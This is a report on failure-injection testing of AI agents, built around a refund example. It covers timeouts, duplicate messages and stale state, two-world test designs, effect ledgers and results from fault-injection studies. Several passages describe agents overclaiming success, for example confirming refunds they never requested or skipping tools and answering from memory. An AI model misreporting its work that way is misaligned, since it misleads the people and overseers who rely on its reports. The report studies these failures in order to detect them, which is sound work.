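# Failure-Injection Testing for AI Agent Workflows

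## What is a failure-injection test for an AI agent, and why run one?

A failure-injection test checks what an AI agent does when something it relies on breaks. The tester picks a task and an agent, introduces a controlled fault at a chosen tool call (such as a reply that never arrives or an order record that is out of date), records what the agent does next and scores the outcome. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of how much such tests can prove, describes the usual procedure similarly. The tests matter most for agents that move money, change records or send messages, because restarting the program will not undo the effects of a badly handled fault.

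### The agent loop and the refund example

In this report, an AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which gives the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. The agent framework, which is the ordinary software around the model, extracts the call, sends it to the right service, waits for the answer and adds that answer to the text the model receives on its next turn. This repeats until the model writes a final message instead of another call, or the framework reaches its turn limit. Many tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared interface for tool calls.

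Some tool calls are reads, which only return information, and others are writes, which change something outside the agent. A task of several steps that includes at least one write is a side-effecting workflow. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for recovery after faults, treats every call as producing both a return value for the agent and a change in the state of the outside world, which is nil for a read. With a write, the service may make the change and the network may then lose the return value before it reaches the agent.

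An invented example, with illustrative numbers, makes this concrete. A customer bought goods for 300 dollars, sent back one item worth 120 dollars and wants the money. The shop's refund rule lets its support agent refund up to 200 dollars per order without approval. The agent has five steps to carry out:

1. Read the order.
2. Check the refund rule.
3. Refund 120 dollars.
4. Close the support ticket.
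5. Email the customer to confirm the refund.

Steps 1 and 2 are reads. The rest are writes, and some are harder to undo than others. A colleague can reopen the ticket, but nobody can unsend the email. The shop can charge a mistaken refund back to the card, though the customer will see both entries on the statement and may well complain.

### Why an agent may not know what it did

Engineers who work on distributed systems (programs spread over several machines that exchange messages) distinguish a fault from a failure. In an agent test, the fault is the condition the tester introduces, such as a lost reply, and the failure is the harm that may follow, such as a second refund. Many faults cause no failure, and the test is meant to show which ones do. The same event can be a failure or a fault, depending on the observer's position. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) note in *Tool-Calling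 LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* that a failure of the tool server is an external fault from the client's side. This is why people use "failure injection" and "fault injection" for the same practice.

Suppose the agent sends the refund call and the framework reports a timeout 30 seconds later. The request may never have reached the payment service, or the service may have paid the 120 dollars and its reply may have been lost. The agent receives the same error message either way. Retrying would pay the customer twice if the first refund went through, while continuing to step 4 would leave the customer unpaid if it didn't. Xu (2026) points out in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* that stopping doesn't resolve the problem either, because nobody then knows whether the refund was paid.

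The problem is older than AI agents, and reading the error message more cleverly does not solve it. To study it, Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built a sandbox of six simulated services whose error responses were byte-identical whether or not the write had taken effect. The agent faces an ambiguous outcome because the refund may have happened, may not have happened, or may still be on its way and land after the agent has stopped waiting. For this reason, Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, keep one record of events in the world and another of what the agent's software has observed. Only the second can list the refund as "unknown", since in the first it either happened or did not.

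The natural response is to list the refunds on the order and check whether the new one is there. Such a read-back works if reads are up to date, but search indexes and listings commonly lag behind writes. If the lag is λ, a read at time t shows only the writes that took effect before t − λ. In Li's sandbox, the mail service's search runs 120 seconds behind. An agent that gets an error from the mail tool and searches the sent folder ten seconds later will find nothing, even if the email went out. If it concludes that the email wasn't sent, it will send it again. Real services have such delays too; *RetryBench* (2026) cites Amazon's documentation of delayed visibility in the interface to EC2, its service for renting virtual machines.

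Some writes are harmless to repeat because they are idempotent, meaning that doing them several times leaves the same result as doing them once. Setting the ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent. The refund in the example is not, because the order came to 300 dollars, so a second payment of 120 would still keep the total refunded below what the customer paid, and the payment service would have no reason to reject it. An action's name doesn't show whether it is idempotent. The refund tool in Li's billing service is naturally idempotent, but another shop's might issue a new payment with every call. A service can also make a risky write safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that lets it recognise copies of the same request.

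Idempotence and reversibility are different properties. Deleting a file twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but the file may be impossible to recover.

The transport that carries the agent's requests can also cause duplicates, even when the agent doesn't retry. Many messaging systems use at-least-once delivery, which means the system resends a message whenever it receives no acknowledgement. This protects against lost messages but sometimes creates duplicates, because the message may have arrived and only the acknowledgement been lost. If this happens to the refund request, the payment service pays twice, although the agent made one call and received one report of success. The agent sees no error and, unless it routinely checks successful writes, has no reason to look for a duplicate.

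### Where the method comes from

Engineers began injecting faults into hardware in the 1970s, at first by shorting connections on circuit boards and watching what the system did. They later found that software could also produce useful faults, such as by corrupting memory or making a library call return an error. Software testers like the technique because error-handling code rarely runs in normal use, so ordinary tests rarely reach it.

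The best-known descendant comes from the video-streaming company Netflix. On its engineering blog, Netflix (2011) described Chaos Monkey, a tool that disables randomly chosen servers in the live system, and compared it with practising a tyre change at home on a Sunday afternoon before having to do it on a motorway in the rain. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) developed this practice into a general discipline of experimenting on a distributed system to build confidence that it will cope with turbulent conditions in production, such as broken hardware, a surge of requests or a malformed configuration value. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, 2019) described a platform at Netflix that generates and runs the experiments automatically.

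*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) provides some of the better evidence that error handling deserves this attention. The study traced how failures unfolded in a random sample of 198 serious cases that users had reported in five widely used data systems (Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis). Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software correctly signalled an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it wrongly, compared with 25% of the other failures. Some of the error handlers only logged the error, and Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of the error-handling code could easily have exposed the underlying faults in 58% of the catastrophic failures.

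The study gives only mixed support for fault injection, though people often cite it in favour. Yuan and colleagues suspect that trying to run every line of error-handling code would work better than injecting faults at random, because many of the failures needed a rare sequence of events first. Hadoop's developers already had a fault-injection framework, and the failures in the sample are probably the ones it missed. On the other hand, 98% of the failures would appear on three machines or fewer, and a unit test could reproduce 77%. A small test environment will therefore often be enough, provided that the tester injects faults at the points where the software has to make a decision.

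It is unclear how far this carries over to agents, because the five systems store and process data and none of them contains a language model. Their error handling is code, so a tester can list its lines and try to run them all. Much of an agent's error handling is whatever the model produces after reading an error message, which may differ from one run to the next. The tester can't work through that line by line and has to put the agent in the same situation many times.

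Testing an agent also requires a different standard of success from chaos engineering, which mostly tests whether a service stays up. Timeouts, retries and fallbacks are the usual ways to keep it up. One of the catastrophic failures in the 2014 sample was a loss of data in HBase, where the handler only logged an error, and the developers fixed it by adding a retry. In the refund example, though, a retry can cause the damage. An agent that retries everything until it succeeds would do very well on an availability test while paying some customers twice.

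### What ordinary agent evaluation misses

Most benchmarks for tool-using agents don't reveal this problem. Iannillo and colleagues observe that current benchmarks assume tools respond correctly and on time, and *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) makes a similar observation. When Mazumder and Lia disrupted the tools' responses, the agents seldom crashed. More often, they confidently used the incorrect output, which is harder to notice.

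*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an influential older benchmark, builds in this assumption. It tests customer-service agents for a shop and an airline on tasks close to the refund example. The shop has seven tools that write to the database and eight that do not. Every tool is a deterministic function, and those that write change the database and return their answer in the same operation. A tool can therefore refuse a bad request, but its answer cannot go missing after the database has changed. This design is reasonable for measuring whether an agent follows the shop's policy, but it does not test how the agent handles step 3 when the network is unreliable.

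Newer benchmarks inject timeouts, rate limits and partial responses. According to Li, the earlier ones among them measure whether the agent completes the task but don't track whether a write that seemed to fail actually took effect.

Scoring can also miss failures. τ-bench compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one correct final state, so the grader doesn't have to judge every route an agent might take. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can pass this check and still break the policy, for example if the agent issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. The check can also miss a duplicate that is later reversed, even though, as Li writes, "a refunded double charge was still charged". Suppose the agent refunds 120 dollars twice, notices, and charges 120 back. The customer ends up with a net refund of 120 dollars, the ticket is closed and the email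 has gone out, so a comparison of balances finds nothing wrong. But before the correction, the shop had paid out 240 dollars on one order, more than the 200 its rule allows, although neither refund was over the limit on its own.

A final-state check would catch this if the state included a full list of transactions. Even then, the shop's database may have no record of some writes, such as a second email. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a correct-looking final state can hide an extra irreversible action. Failure-injection tests therefore keep an effect ledger, a record of every change actually made, separate from the agent's own report.

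Sah and colleagues ran each task twice from the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault in which the service made the change but its reply was lost. Across 2,880 pairs, the agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. Where the normal run had succeeded, the run with the fault succeeded only 46.7% of the time. The main study used two small open-weight models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, and part of the shortfall comes from simple retry rules combined with services that could not recognise a repeated request, so the 46.7% figure is not an estimate for the best current agents. However, Sah and colleagues report the same kind of gap in a follow-up with commercial models.

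Li found that frontier models explicitly told to act exactly once duplicated a write in only 0.5% of episodes where the reply was lost. They duplicated it in more than half of episodes when the request was still in flight or when the transport delivered it twice. How an agent handles one fault appears to be a poor guide to how it handles another, so a useful test has to cover several.

### Five classes of fault

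Published catalogues divide the field differently; Li uses twelve fault modes and Xu ten classes. For a workflow like the refund, five broad classes take in most of what can go wrong around the agent:

- **Timeout:** the refund call gets no answer in time, and the 120 dollars may or may not have gone out.
- **Duplicate message:** the transport delivers a single refund request twice, and the customer receives 240 dollars.
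- **Stale state:** the agent reads that nobody has refunded the item, and a colleague refunds it by phone before the agent reaches step 3.
- **Policy change:** the shop lowers the limit from 200 to 100 dollars after the agent has checked the rule and before it pays.
- **Partial completion:** the agent's process crashes after the refund, so the ticket stays open, the customer hears nothing, and whoever picks up the ticket next may refund the item again.

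## How is a failure-injection test built and scored?

When a refund tool returns an error, the agent cannot tell whether the customer has received the money. The tester has to decide this in advance because both the agent's correct next step and its score depend on it. The test must inject the error at a point where the tester can either let the refund go through or block it without changing the message the agent receives. The test must also record what the payment service did.

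### Choosing the write and the injection point

The tester starts by choosing a write operation to target. Li labels each candidate by whether repeating it does harm, how reliably the agent can check its status, and whether anyone can undo it. In the refund workflow, step 3 is the obvious target because a repeat costs the shop 120 dollars. The confirmation email is the next choice because nobody can take it back. Closing the ticket is a useful comparison because it is idempotent.

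Where a failure is injected limits what the test can show. The easiest place is the prompt, where the tester describes a timeout in words and the model chooses what to do. *RetryBench* works this way, with one decision per episode from a fixed list of actions. Its main studies cover 1,728 decisions and tightly control the wording. But the model never carries out its choice, and choosing to wait brings no new information, so the method cannot show what an agent does over several turns.

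A tester can also leave the tools alone and falsify only the information the agent gets back. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, the agent receives the current observation, an observation from an earlier state, or an empty observation, while the environment stays the same. This isolates the effect of bad information, but it cannot produce a delayed write, because the environment behaves normally.

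Failures can also be injected into the model's own output. AgentChaos, an earlier tool listed in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), modifies the responses of the model's API. Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing*, a guide to a fault-injection plugin for an agent-building toolkit, describes replacing the model's turn with a refusal or an empty message. These tests show how the surrounding software handles faulty model output. They can't be used to study a lost refund reply, because the refund tool keeps working.

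At the tool boundary, the tester places a proxy (a program that relays messages) between the agent and its tools. The proxy of Iannillo and colleagues can delay a request, drop it or answer it with an error, or it can let the request through and alter the real server's reply. The difference is large for writes. If the proxy answers the refund call itself, the call never reaches the payment service and no money moves. If it lets the service pay and then discards the reply, the agent can receive exactly the same error even though the customer has the money. The main advantage of a proxy is that it works with the agent's real tools, but the tester still needs the service's records to find out what happened to the call.

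Injecting failures inside the service gives the tester the most control. The tester can make a write commit late or twice, commit only half of a batch, and log each change as it happens. Li and Xu both use simulated services for this, so their results apply to a real service only to the extent that the simulation resembles it.

Finally, the tester can disturb the infrastructure by slowing the network, using up capacity or killing a process. This exercises the real retry and timeout code, but the faults are hard to time. The gap between a payment and its reply is short, so a random network cut will usually miss it. Xu avoids this problem by killing the agent's runtime at fixed points in the program, including one after the write but before the runtime has recorded it. Xu acknowledges that this is a milder test than a power cut or a broken disk.

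For the refund, a sandboxed payment service is usually the best choice, with a proxy as the fallback where the team cannot build one.

### Setting the hidden outcome, the trigger and the clock

Li distinguishes five possible states of a write: it never ran, it ran, it will run later, it ran in part, or it ran twice. The tester assigns one of these states to each test run and hides it from the agent.

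The fault then needs a trigger. A common choice is the nth call that matches a given tool and arguments, such as the first refund call for a particular order. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026), an offline benchmark of tool errors, offers this option as well as triggers that fire at random from a fixed seed. If the agent mistypes the order number in its first refund call, the service would reject that call even without the fault. Firing the fault on it would leave the run without the hidden refund it is meant to contain. Li therefore lets such a call receive its real error and keeps the trigger active for the next one.

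The test uses a virtual clock instead of real time. A timeout moves the clock forward by 30 seconds, and the tester doesn't have to sit through a two-hour wait. A late refund also arrives at the same simulated time for every agent, however long the model takes to generate its text.

The seed fixes the customers, the amounts and the delays, so every agent faces the same situation, but it does not fix the agent's behaviour. *Chronicle* (2026), which describes a way to replay recorded agent runs, points out that a language model's output is not exactly reproducible even at temperature zero, the setting that should make it choose the most likely text each time. When Li ran the same world twice, the agent's first action after the timeout matched in only 82% of cases, so a tester has to repeat each run.

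The alternative is to test without a live model. Xu collected 96 model responses beforehand and fed the same ones to every version of the runtime. This makes comparisons between runtimes much cleaner, but the 7,513 trials on each of two platforms don't measure what a model does after reading an error message.

### Two worlds behind one error message

The most useful test design in this literature runs each ambiguous fault in two versions. For example, an agent requests a refund and gets the same timeout in both, but in World A the refund never ran, while in World B it ran and the reply was lost. *RetryBench* credits this matched design to Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), and Li uses it too.

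The table shows how three simple agents would fare, assuming the list of refunds is up to date and no request is still pending.

| What the agent does after the timeout | World A: refund never ran | World B: refund ran, reply lost |
|---|---|---|
| Always retries | 1 refund | 2 refunds |
| Never retries and carries on | 0 refunds | 1 refund |
| Reads the refund list and retries only if the refund is missing | 1 refund | 1 refund |

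Only a test with both worlds shows that the third agent is better than the other two. The first agent gets full marks if the test contains only World A, even though it pays twice whenever a reply is lost. The second gets full marks if the test contains only World B, even though it leaves customers unpaid whenever a request is lost.

Li calls two hidden outcomes, *s* and *s′*, observation-equivalent if they are equally likely to produce the response *o* (P(*o* | *s*) = P(*o* | *s′*)) and if every read made before the write becomes visible returns the same result under both. In practice, the error must match byte for byte and the clock must advance by the same amount. Otherwise, the agent could pass by recognising the test from a difference in wording or timing. Li checked for such leaks by comparing agents' first actions under the two outcomes. The actions matched in 87% of pairs, no less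 often than in repeated runs with the same outcome, which suggests that the agents had no such clues.

*RetryBench* extends the pair to three worlds for the case where an unreliable lookup has told the agent that its write was "not found". The write has failed for good in the first world, is still running in the second, and has finished but isn't visible yet in the third. The benchmark computes the result of a single model decision in all three. Retrying with the original idempotency key leaves one effect in every world, while retrying with a different key leaves one in the first world and two in each of the others.

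Checking each decision in all three worlds exposes lucky guesses. In one condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna made 40 decisions while the prompt displayed a second, invalid key under the label "Candidate recovery key". Ten decisions used the right key and came out well in all three worlds, which gives 30 good results. Eleven used the invalid key and came out well only where the original write had failed, which adds 11. The total of 41 good results out of 120 does not show that more than a quarter of them were luck. A count of duplicates does not show whether the model completed the recovery. Under two other labels, the model caused no duplicates, but it completed a safe recovery in 39 of 40 decisions under one and only 22 of 40 under the other. The remaining decisions left the matter unresolved.

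### Controls and receipts

A failed run means little unless the tester knows that the injected fault caused the failure. The basic control is a run without any fault. More than half of Xu's trials were fault-free, and all 1,000 fault-free operations succeeded in all four main runtime versions. If the tester uses a proxy, a second control is a run in which the proxy is present but changes nothing. The tool built by Iannillo and colleagues has a setting for this. If agents do worse with the idle proxy than without it, the proxy is causing some of the failures.

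The tester also needs proof that the fault fired. A receipt is a log entry, written by the test harness, that records which call the fault hit and what it did. Xu's first round included 500 trials on each platform that were supposed to lose or delay a reply, but without receipts Xu could not verify that they had. Xu recorded all of these trials as "unknown" and ran a new set with receipts. On Linux, the receipts confirmed all 500 faults. On Windows, one trial timed out during start-up and stayed unknown. The harness writes receipts while the fault is in progress, which may slightly disturb the timing.

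Some agents never reach the fault. An agent that gives up after reading the order will never pay a refund twice, but this shouldn't count in its favour. Li excludes such runs from the fault results and reports separately how often the trigger fired.

The test harness may contain mistakes, and scripted agents are an easy way to find them. Li wrote simple programs that follow a fixed rule and checked that each got the expected score. For example, an agent that always retries should produce duplicates only where the first write committed. If it produces them in World A, where the first write did not commit, the error is in the harness.

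### Scoring from the effect ledger

The tester scores a run by checking what the agent and its runtime recorded against the effect ledger. The tester should read the ledger only after all pending operations have settled, since a refund may go through after the agent has finished. The first four outcomes below follow Xu's definitions, and the last two follow Li's.

| Outcome | Effect ledger | Agent's or runtime's record | Refund example |
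|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate effect | More than one effect for one intended action | Any | The shop pays 120 dollars twice |
| Lost effect | No effect | Action completed | The runtime lists a refund that nobody paid |
| Orphaned effect | An effect | No final entry | The shop has paid, but the runtime still lists the refund as in progress |
| Ambiguous outcome | Effect or no effect | Runtime cannot determine which | The runtime lists the refund as unknown |
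| Collateral damage | A change to a record outside the task | Any | The agent refunds another customer's order |
| Overclaim | Task failed, or a duplicate remains | Agent reports completion | The agent reports success and the customer has no money |

These outcomes can overlap. A run may contain both a duplicate and an overclaim, and the tester should report both.

Exactly-once success is scored using two counts for each required effect. Let *n* be the number of times the effect should happen, *x* the number of times it happened during the run, and *l* the number of instances remaining at the end. Li counts the task as successful if *l* reaches *n* for every required effect and the agent has damaged nothing else. Exactly-once success also requires that *x* never exceeds *n*. If the agent issues a refund twice when one was required and then reverses one payment, *n* = 1, *x* = 2 and *l* =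 1, so the run meets Li's criterion but is not an exactly-once success.

The tester has to decide what counts as a repeat. Xu counts recorded operations, so setting a ticket to the same value twice counts as a duplicate even though the second operation doesn't change the ticket. This measures the runtime's behaviour accurately but overstates the harm. For the refund workflow, it makes sense to count repeated payments and emails as failures and to note repeated ticket closures without penalising them.

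A test still needs the ledger even if it limits the number of tool calls. Sigdel and Baral compute the share of tasks that an agent solves within *k* calls, so endless retrying doesn't raise the agent's score. But a single careless retry can pay the customer twice and still fall within the limit.

### What a language model can and cannot judge

Many testing tools have a second language model read the transcript and grade the agent. The evaluators in Strands Agents' toolkit, for example, grade how clearly the agent explained the failure, how much of the goal it achieved and how sensibly it tried to recover.

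Such judges can be fairly reliable on these questions. Mazumder and Lia had a model and two people label the same 224 examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was between 0.69 and 0.87 for the model and each person, and between 0.66 and 0.85 for the two people. Mazumder and Lia still use fixed rules for the main pass or fail verdict and warn that the judge may flag too many failures.

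A transcript can lack the evidence needed to detect a duplicate, and a better judge would not fix that. If the agent retries without checking, the transcript shows a timeout followed by a successful refund in both World A and World B, but the customer has 120 dollars in one and 240 in the other. Because nothing in the text distinguishes the two runs, a judge that sees only the transcript has to give them the same grade.

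A program can also check for overclaims if the agent has to finish with a structured report. Li's agents end each task by giving a status and a list of operations they are unsure about, which a program can compare with the ledger. A judge is then needed only for questions such as whether the email to the customer was clear and honest.

### Eight forbidden patterns

A ledger total can look right even when the agent took an unacceptable risk along the way. Trofimov and Novikov describe such cases by writing each run as a history of attempts, outside effects and observations. They list eight patterns, grouped into three families, that a safe history should not contain.

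The first family covers acting on an unknown outcome. After the refund times out, the agent may send it again and pay twice (a duplicated effect), or close the case even though no refund was sent (a missing effect). It may also charge 120 dollars back to the card to cancel a refund that may never have happened. Trofimov and Novikov call this an orphaned compensation, and they count it as a violation even if the refund did go through, because the agent was guessing. This is unrelated to Xu's orphaned effect, in which the payment is real but the runtime's entry for it is incomplete.

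The second family concerns effects that outlive their purpose or come too early:

- The shop abandons the case, but the refund stays paid (uncompensated residue).
- A refund above the limit goes out while a manager is still deciding, and the manager then refuses it (premature externalization).
- The email quotes the reference number of a provisional refund that another branch of the workflow cancels (contaminated speculation).

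The remaining two patterns involve someone other than the agent. The agent and a colleague may change the same order without seeing each other's work, so the result depends on who was faster (conflicting externalization). Or the customer may read the confirmation and spend the money before the shop reverses the refund, and then the reversal cannot undo the purchase (phantom compensation).

The catalogue helps with diagnosis because it lists what a tool must provide to prevent each pattern. Preventing a duplicated effect requires a service that can detect repeated requests, and preventing an orphaned compensation requires a way to check what has already happened. If the refund tool offers neither, a failed test may be due more to the tool than to the agent.

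Trofimov and Novikov conjecture that their three families are complete, but they exclude decisions based on outdated reads, policy breaches, poor planning and workflows that never finish. A tester who wants to cover stale state and policy changes has to write separate rules for them.

### A complete specification for the refund

The following specification tests step 3 against a timeout. All numbers are illustrative.

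- **Starting state:** The order is worth 300 dollars. The customer has returned an item worth 120 dollars, and the shop has refunded nothing. The rule allows refunds of up to 200 dollars per order without approval. The ticket is open and no email has gone out.
- **Tool contract:** The refund tool accepts no idempotency key and pays again on every valid call. A request takes effect within 30 seconds or never. The refund list is always up to date. The tool descriptions contain all of this, so the agent can read it.
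- **Trigger:** The fault hits the first refund call for this order that the payment service would accept. It fires once. Invalid calls receive their real errors and leave it armed.
- **Observation:** The clock advances by 30 seconds and the agent receives a timeout message, identical in both worlds.
- **Hidden outcome:** In World A, the service pays nothing. In World B, it pays 120 dollars immediately and the reply disappears.
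- **Permitted recoveries:** The agent may read the refund list, then repeat the refund if it is missing or continue if it is there. It may instead hand the case to a colleague, provided that it names the refund as uncertain, leaves the ticket open and sends no confirmation.
- **Invariants:** Refunds on the order never exceed 120 dollars at any moment. The agent neither closes the ticket nor confirms the refund before the payment is in the ledger. No other order, ticket or customer record changes.
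- **Pass rule:** A run passes if the settled ledger contains one refund of 120 dollars, a closed ticket and one email, if the agent broke no invariant and used a permitted recovery, and if its final report is accurate. A correct hand-over counts as a safe stop. Everything else is a failure. A run without a receipt counts as unknown.

The 30-second guarantee in the tool contract makes the specification fair. Without it, the first request might still go through after the agent saw an empty refund list. The guarantee means that an empty list after the timeout proves the refund did not happen, so the agent can safely try again.

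An agent that retries without checking also fails in World A, even though the ledger looks perfect, because it had no grounds for the retry. The tester should report the pass rate for each world separately. An agent that reads the refund list but closes the ticket regardless of what it finds could pass every run of World B and none of World A, and an average of 50% would hide this. The tester should also report safe stops in their own column, because an agent that hands over every case does no damage but is of little use to the shop.

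Small changes turn this specification into tests for other faults. If the service pays twice and returns a success message, the test covers duplicate messages. If the limit drops to 100 dollars between steps 2 and 3, the test covers a policy change, and paying the refund without approval becomes the failure.

### What existing tools offer

Few ready-made tools can produce World B, where the refund goes out but the agent sees a timeout. In the Strands toolkit, simulated timeouts and network errors cancel the tool call, so the write never runs. Other effects let the tool run and then shorten, remove or garble parts of its reply. The refund would then go out, but the agent would get a damaged reply instead of a timeout. The toolkit attaches each fault to a tool by name, and its guide describes no setting for targeting the nth call. It can, however, automatically add a fault-free version of every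 test case.

AgentCheck, the workbench by Mazumder and Lia, lets the tester select a particular call. It first runs the agent with its real tools and records the replies, then runs it again with one reply changed and the other matching replies taken from the recording. If the tester hasn't reset the payment service between runs, a refund that appears to time out in the second run may already exist from the first. An agent passes a timeout test if it admits the error and invents nothing, so it could refund the customer twice and still pass. For the weakest agent in the study, adding automatic retries raised the success rate on some tool errors from 30% to 100%. Retries are a real improvement for reads, but they would pay the customer twice if applied to the refund in World B.

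The benchmark by Sigdel and Baral applies its faults before the simulated tool executes, which again suggests World A. The proxy by Iannillo and colleagues drops calls and generates error messages on the request side, but it can also access replies, so it could naturally be extended to cover the other case.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* gives broader advice. It recommends testing for tool failures, coordination failures such as duplicate delivery, and business process problems such as a late approval. It also names Amazon products for scoring agents and for disrupting networks and servers. The checklist is sensible, but it does not mention a write that commits and then reports failure.

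Adding that case takes little code. In a sandbox, a developer can wrap the refund function so that it makes the payment, adds a line to the effect ledger and then raises a timeout error. A switch that skips the payment turns World B into World A but keeps the error message the same.

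## Which faults occur in practice, and how well do agents cope?

The obvious faults to test first are the ones that occur most often. The most detailed public data on this come from bug reports, which are useful but don't show how often tools fail in use.

### What the bug reports contain

Iannillo and colleagues wanted the faults their proxy, MCP-Injector, injects to resemble the ones developers report. In September 2025 they took 1,774 active open-source repositories of MCP tool servers from two public registries and collected up to 200 recent issues (usually bug reports or requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes) from each. After they removed duplicates, build problems and non-English threads, 57,240 threads remained. GPT-4o labelled each one by the type of failure and how long it lasted. Two researchers also labelled a sample of 117 threads by hand, and the paper reports a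 Cohen's kappa of 0.93 for type and 0.80 for duration.

Only 13,824 of the 57,240 threads clearly described a failure. Another 42,411 described no failure, and the rest were unclear. The 13,824 reports divide as follows.

| Type of failure | Share of reports | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 71.2% | The refund tool returns an error message |
| Silent wrong content | 19.1% | The order lookup returns a wrong price |
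| Timing fault | 9.7% | The refund tool answers very late or never |

By duration, 91.3% of the failures were permanent, meaning every call failed until somebody fixed the cause. Another 8.0% were intermittent (they came and went), and 0.75% were transient (they cleared up without help). Permanent explicit errors made up 65.6% of the reports.

### Why these shares are not failure rates

People don't report every fault they meet. A developer whose tool fails on every call can reproduce the problem and can't continue until someone fixes it, so they have a good reason to report it. If a call times out and works on the second try, the developer loses a few seconds and probably moves on. Transient faults could therefore be the most common kind in daily use and still make up under 1% of the reports. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call their mix a stress profile. To support its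 general shape, they cite a study of 520 software faults from space missions, in which 61.4% were consistently reproducible, a much smaller majority than in their own mix.

The reports also don't record how many calls succeeded, and one thread about a broken tool may represent a single failed call or a million. The data can show that explicit errors are more common than timing faults among reported failures, but not how likely the next refund call is to fail.

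The data leaves out some faults because the six failure types that Iannillo and colleagues use all describe a tool's answer to a single call. None of them covers a refund request that the transport delivers twice, a limit that changes halfway through a task, or a crash of the agent's own process. Stale order data might count as wrong content, but only if someone noticed it. Of the five fault classes for the refund workflow, only the timeout clearly appears in the data, and the absence of the others is not evidence that they are rare.

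### How agents coped with the reported mix

Iannillo and colleagues then injected faults in these proportions into 25 tasks, each using the tools of one server. They combined two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model (20 billion and 120 billion parameters) with three agent frameworks, and ran every task with no proxy, with an idle proxy and with faults. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 1,350 runs. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, scored the results out of ten.

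The average task score fell by 60%, from 8.08 with the idle proxy to 3.23 with faults. Few agents crashed or ran out of time, and between 88% and 97% of the runs with faults finished, depending on the model and framework. Even among tasks that finished under both conditions, the score fell by 57%. A monitoring system that only checks whether the agent has finished would have missed most of the drop.

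It is harder to say how much of the fall the agents caused, because almost all the injected faults were permanent. Only 9 of the 1,905 that fired were transient or intermittent. If the only tool for a job stays broken throughout the run, even an ideal agent can only report the problem. The 60% therefore reflects both poor handling and tasks that had become impossible. It is also of almost no use for judging how agents handle temporary faults, where the decision to retry matters most.

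Some agents avoided the faults by not using the tools. In one run, the agent did every unit conversion from memory, and the judge gave it 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. Skipping the tools does little harm if the arithmetic is right, but in the refund workflow the agent would be confirming a refund it had never requested, which is an overclaim. In two of the three frameworks, Iannillo and colleagues found such runs about as often when the proxy was idle, so the faults mostly exposed a habit the agents already had.

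### Model size and framework

The larger model was no more tolerant of faults than the smaller one. It finished 91.1% of its runs under faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model, and it kept no larger share of its fault-free score. However, the confidence interval for the difference in that share runs from −0.39 to 0.37, so either model could have a real advantage. The larger model also received more faults per run (4.6 against 3.9). The experiment used only two models from one family, 25 tasks and a language model as judge, so it gives some reason to doubt that a bigger model will fix the problem but doesn't rule out that size sometimes helps.

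The framework may matter more. Agents built with LangChain, a widely used toolkit, lost less of their score than agents in the other two frameworks. But they received 2.3 faults per run, compared with 8.6 for agents in the framework that planned several calls at once. Iannillo and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of better error handling from the effect of receiving fewer faults, and they treat the result as suggestive.

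*Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, the project page of AgentChaos, describes 65 ways to damage a language model's replies. These include server errors, timeouts, empty replies, replies cut to 30% of their length, garbled characters and the wrong data format, each applied to the text or the tool call, once or repeatedly. The project tested five agent systems with four models on seven benchmarks of programming, mathematics and general knowledge. On one programming benchmark, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the faults reduced the share of problems that MapCoder solved at the first attempt by 48.6 percentage points. The drop was 18.5 points for EvoMAC, which revises its work repeatedly, whereas MapCoder passes work down a fixed pipeline.

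MapCoder is the most fragile system under all four models, by a wide margin, but the order of the other three changes with the model. A system in which several agents debate the answer is the second most fragile of the four with Claude and the least fragile with GPT-5.2. These figures only partly support the page's conclusion that architecture determines robustness and that the systems rank identically under every model. A fixed pipeline does seem to be a weakness, whichever model runs it.

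Stronger models can do worse on some faults. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports that agents that could consult a graph neural network (a model trained to classify items from their links to other items) mostly copied its output, and that stronger models did so more completely. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, summarises a similar result from *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study of faults in groups of cooperating agents. Under a fault named "Blind Trust", GPT-5 scored 6.3% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%, which Meiklejohn attributes to GPT-5's strict compliance. A team should probably test the exact model and framework it plans to use, and test again when it changes either.

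### How exposure grows with the length of a task

An agent that makes more calls will usually meet more faults. Suppose each step has a chance *q* of a fault and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one fault in *n* steps is then

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each step independently has a 10% chance of a fault, a ten-step workflow has about a 65% chance of at least one fault (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the five-step refund has a 41% chance. At 1% per step, the chance for ten steps is a little under 10%.

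The 10% fault rate per step is illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that faults are independent. If an outage hits either all ten steps or none, the chance of meeting a fault stays at 10%. Real outages tend to cluster, so the true figure will often lie between 10% and the figure for independent faults. Retries raise the chance of meeting a fault, because each one is another call that can fail.

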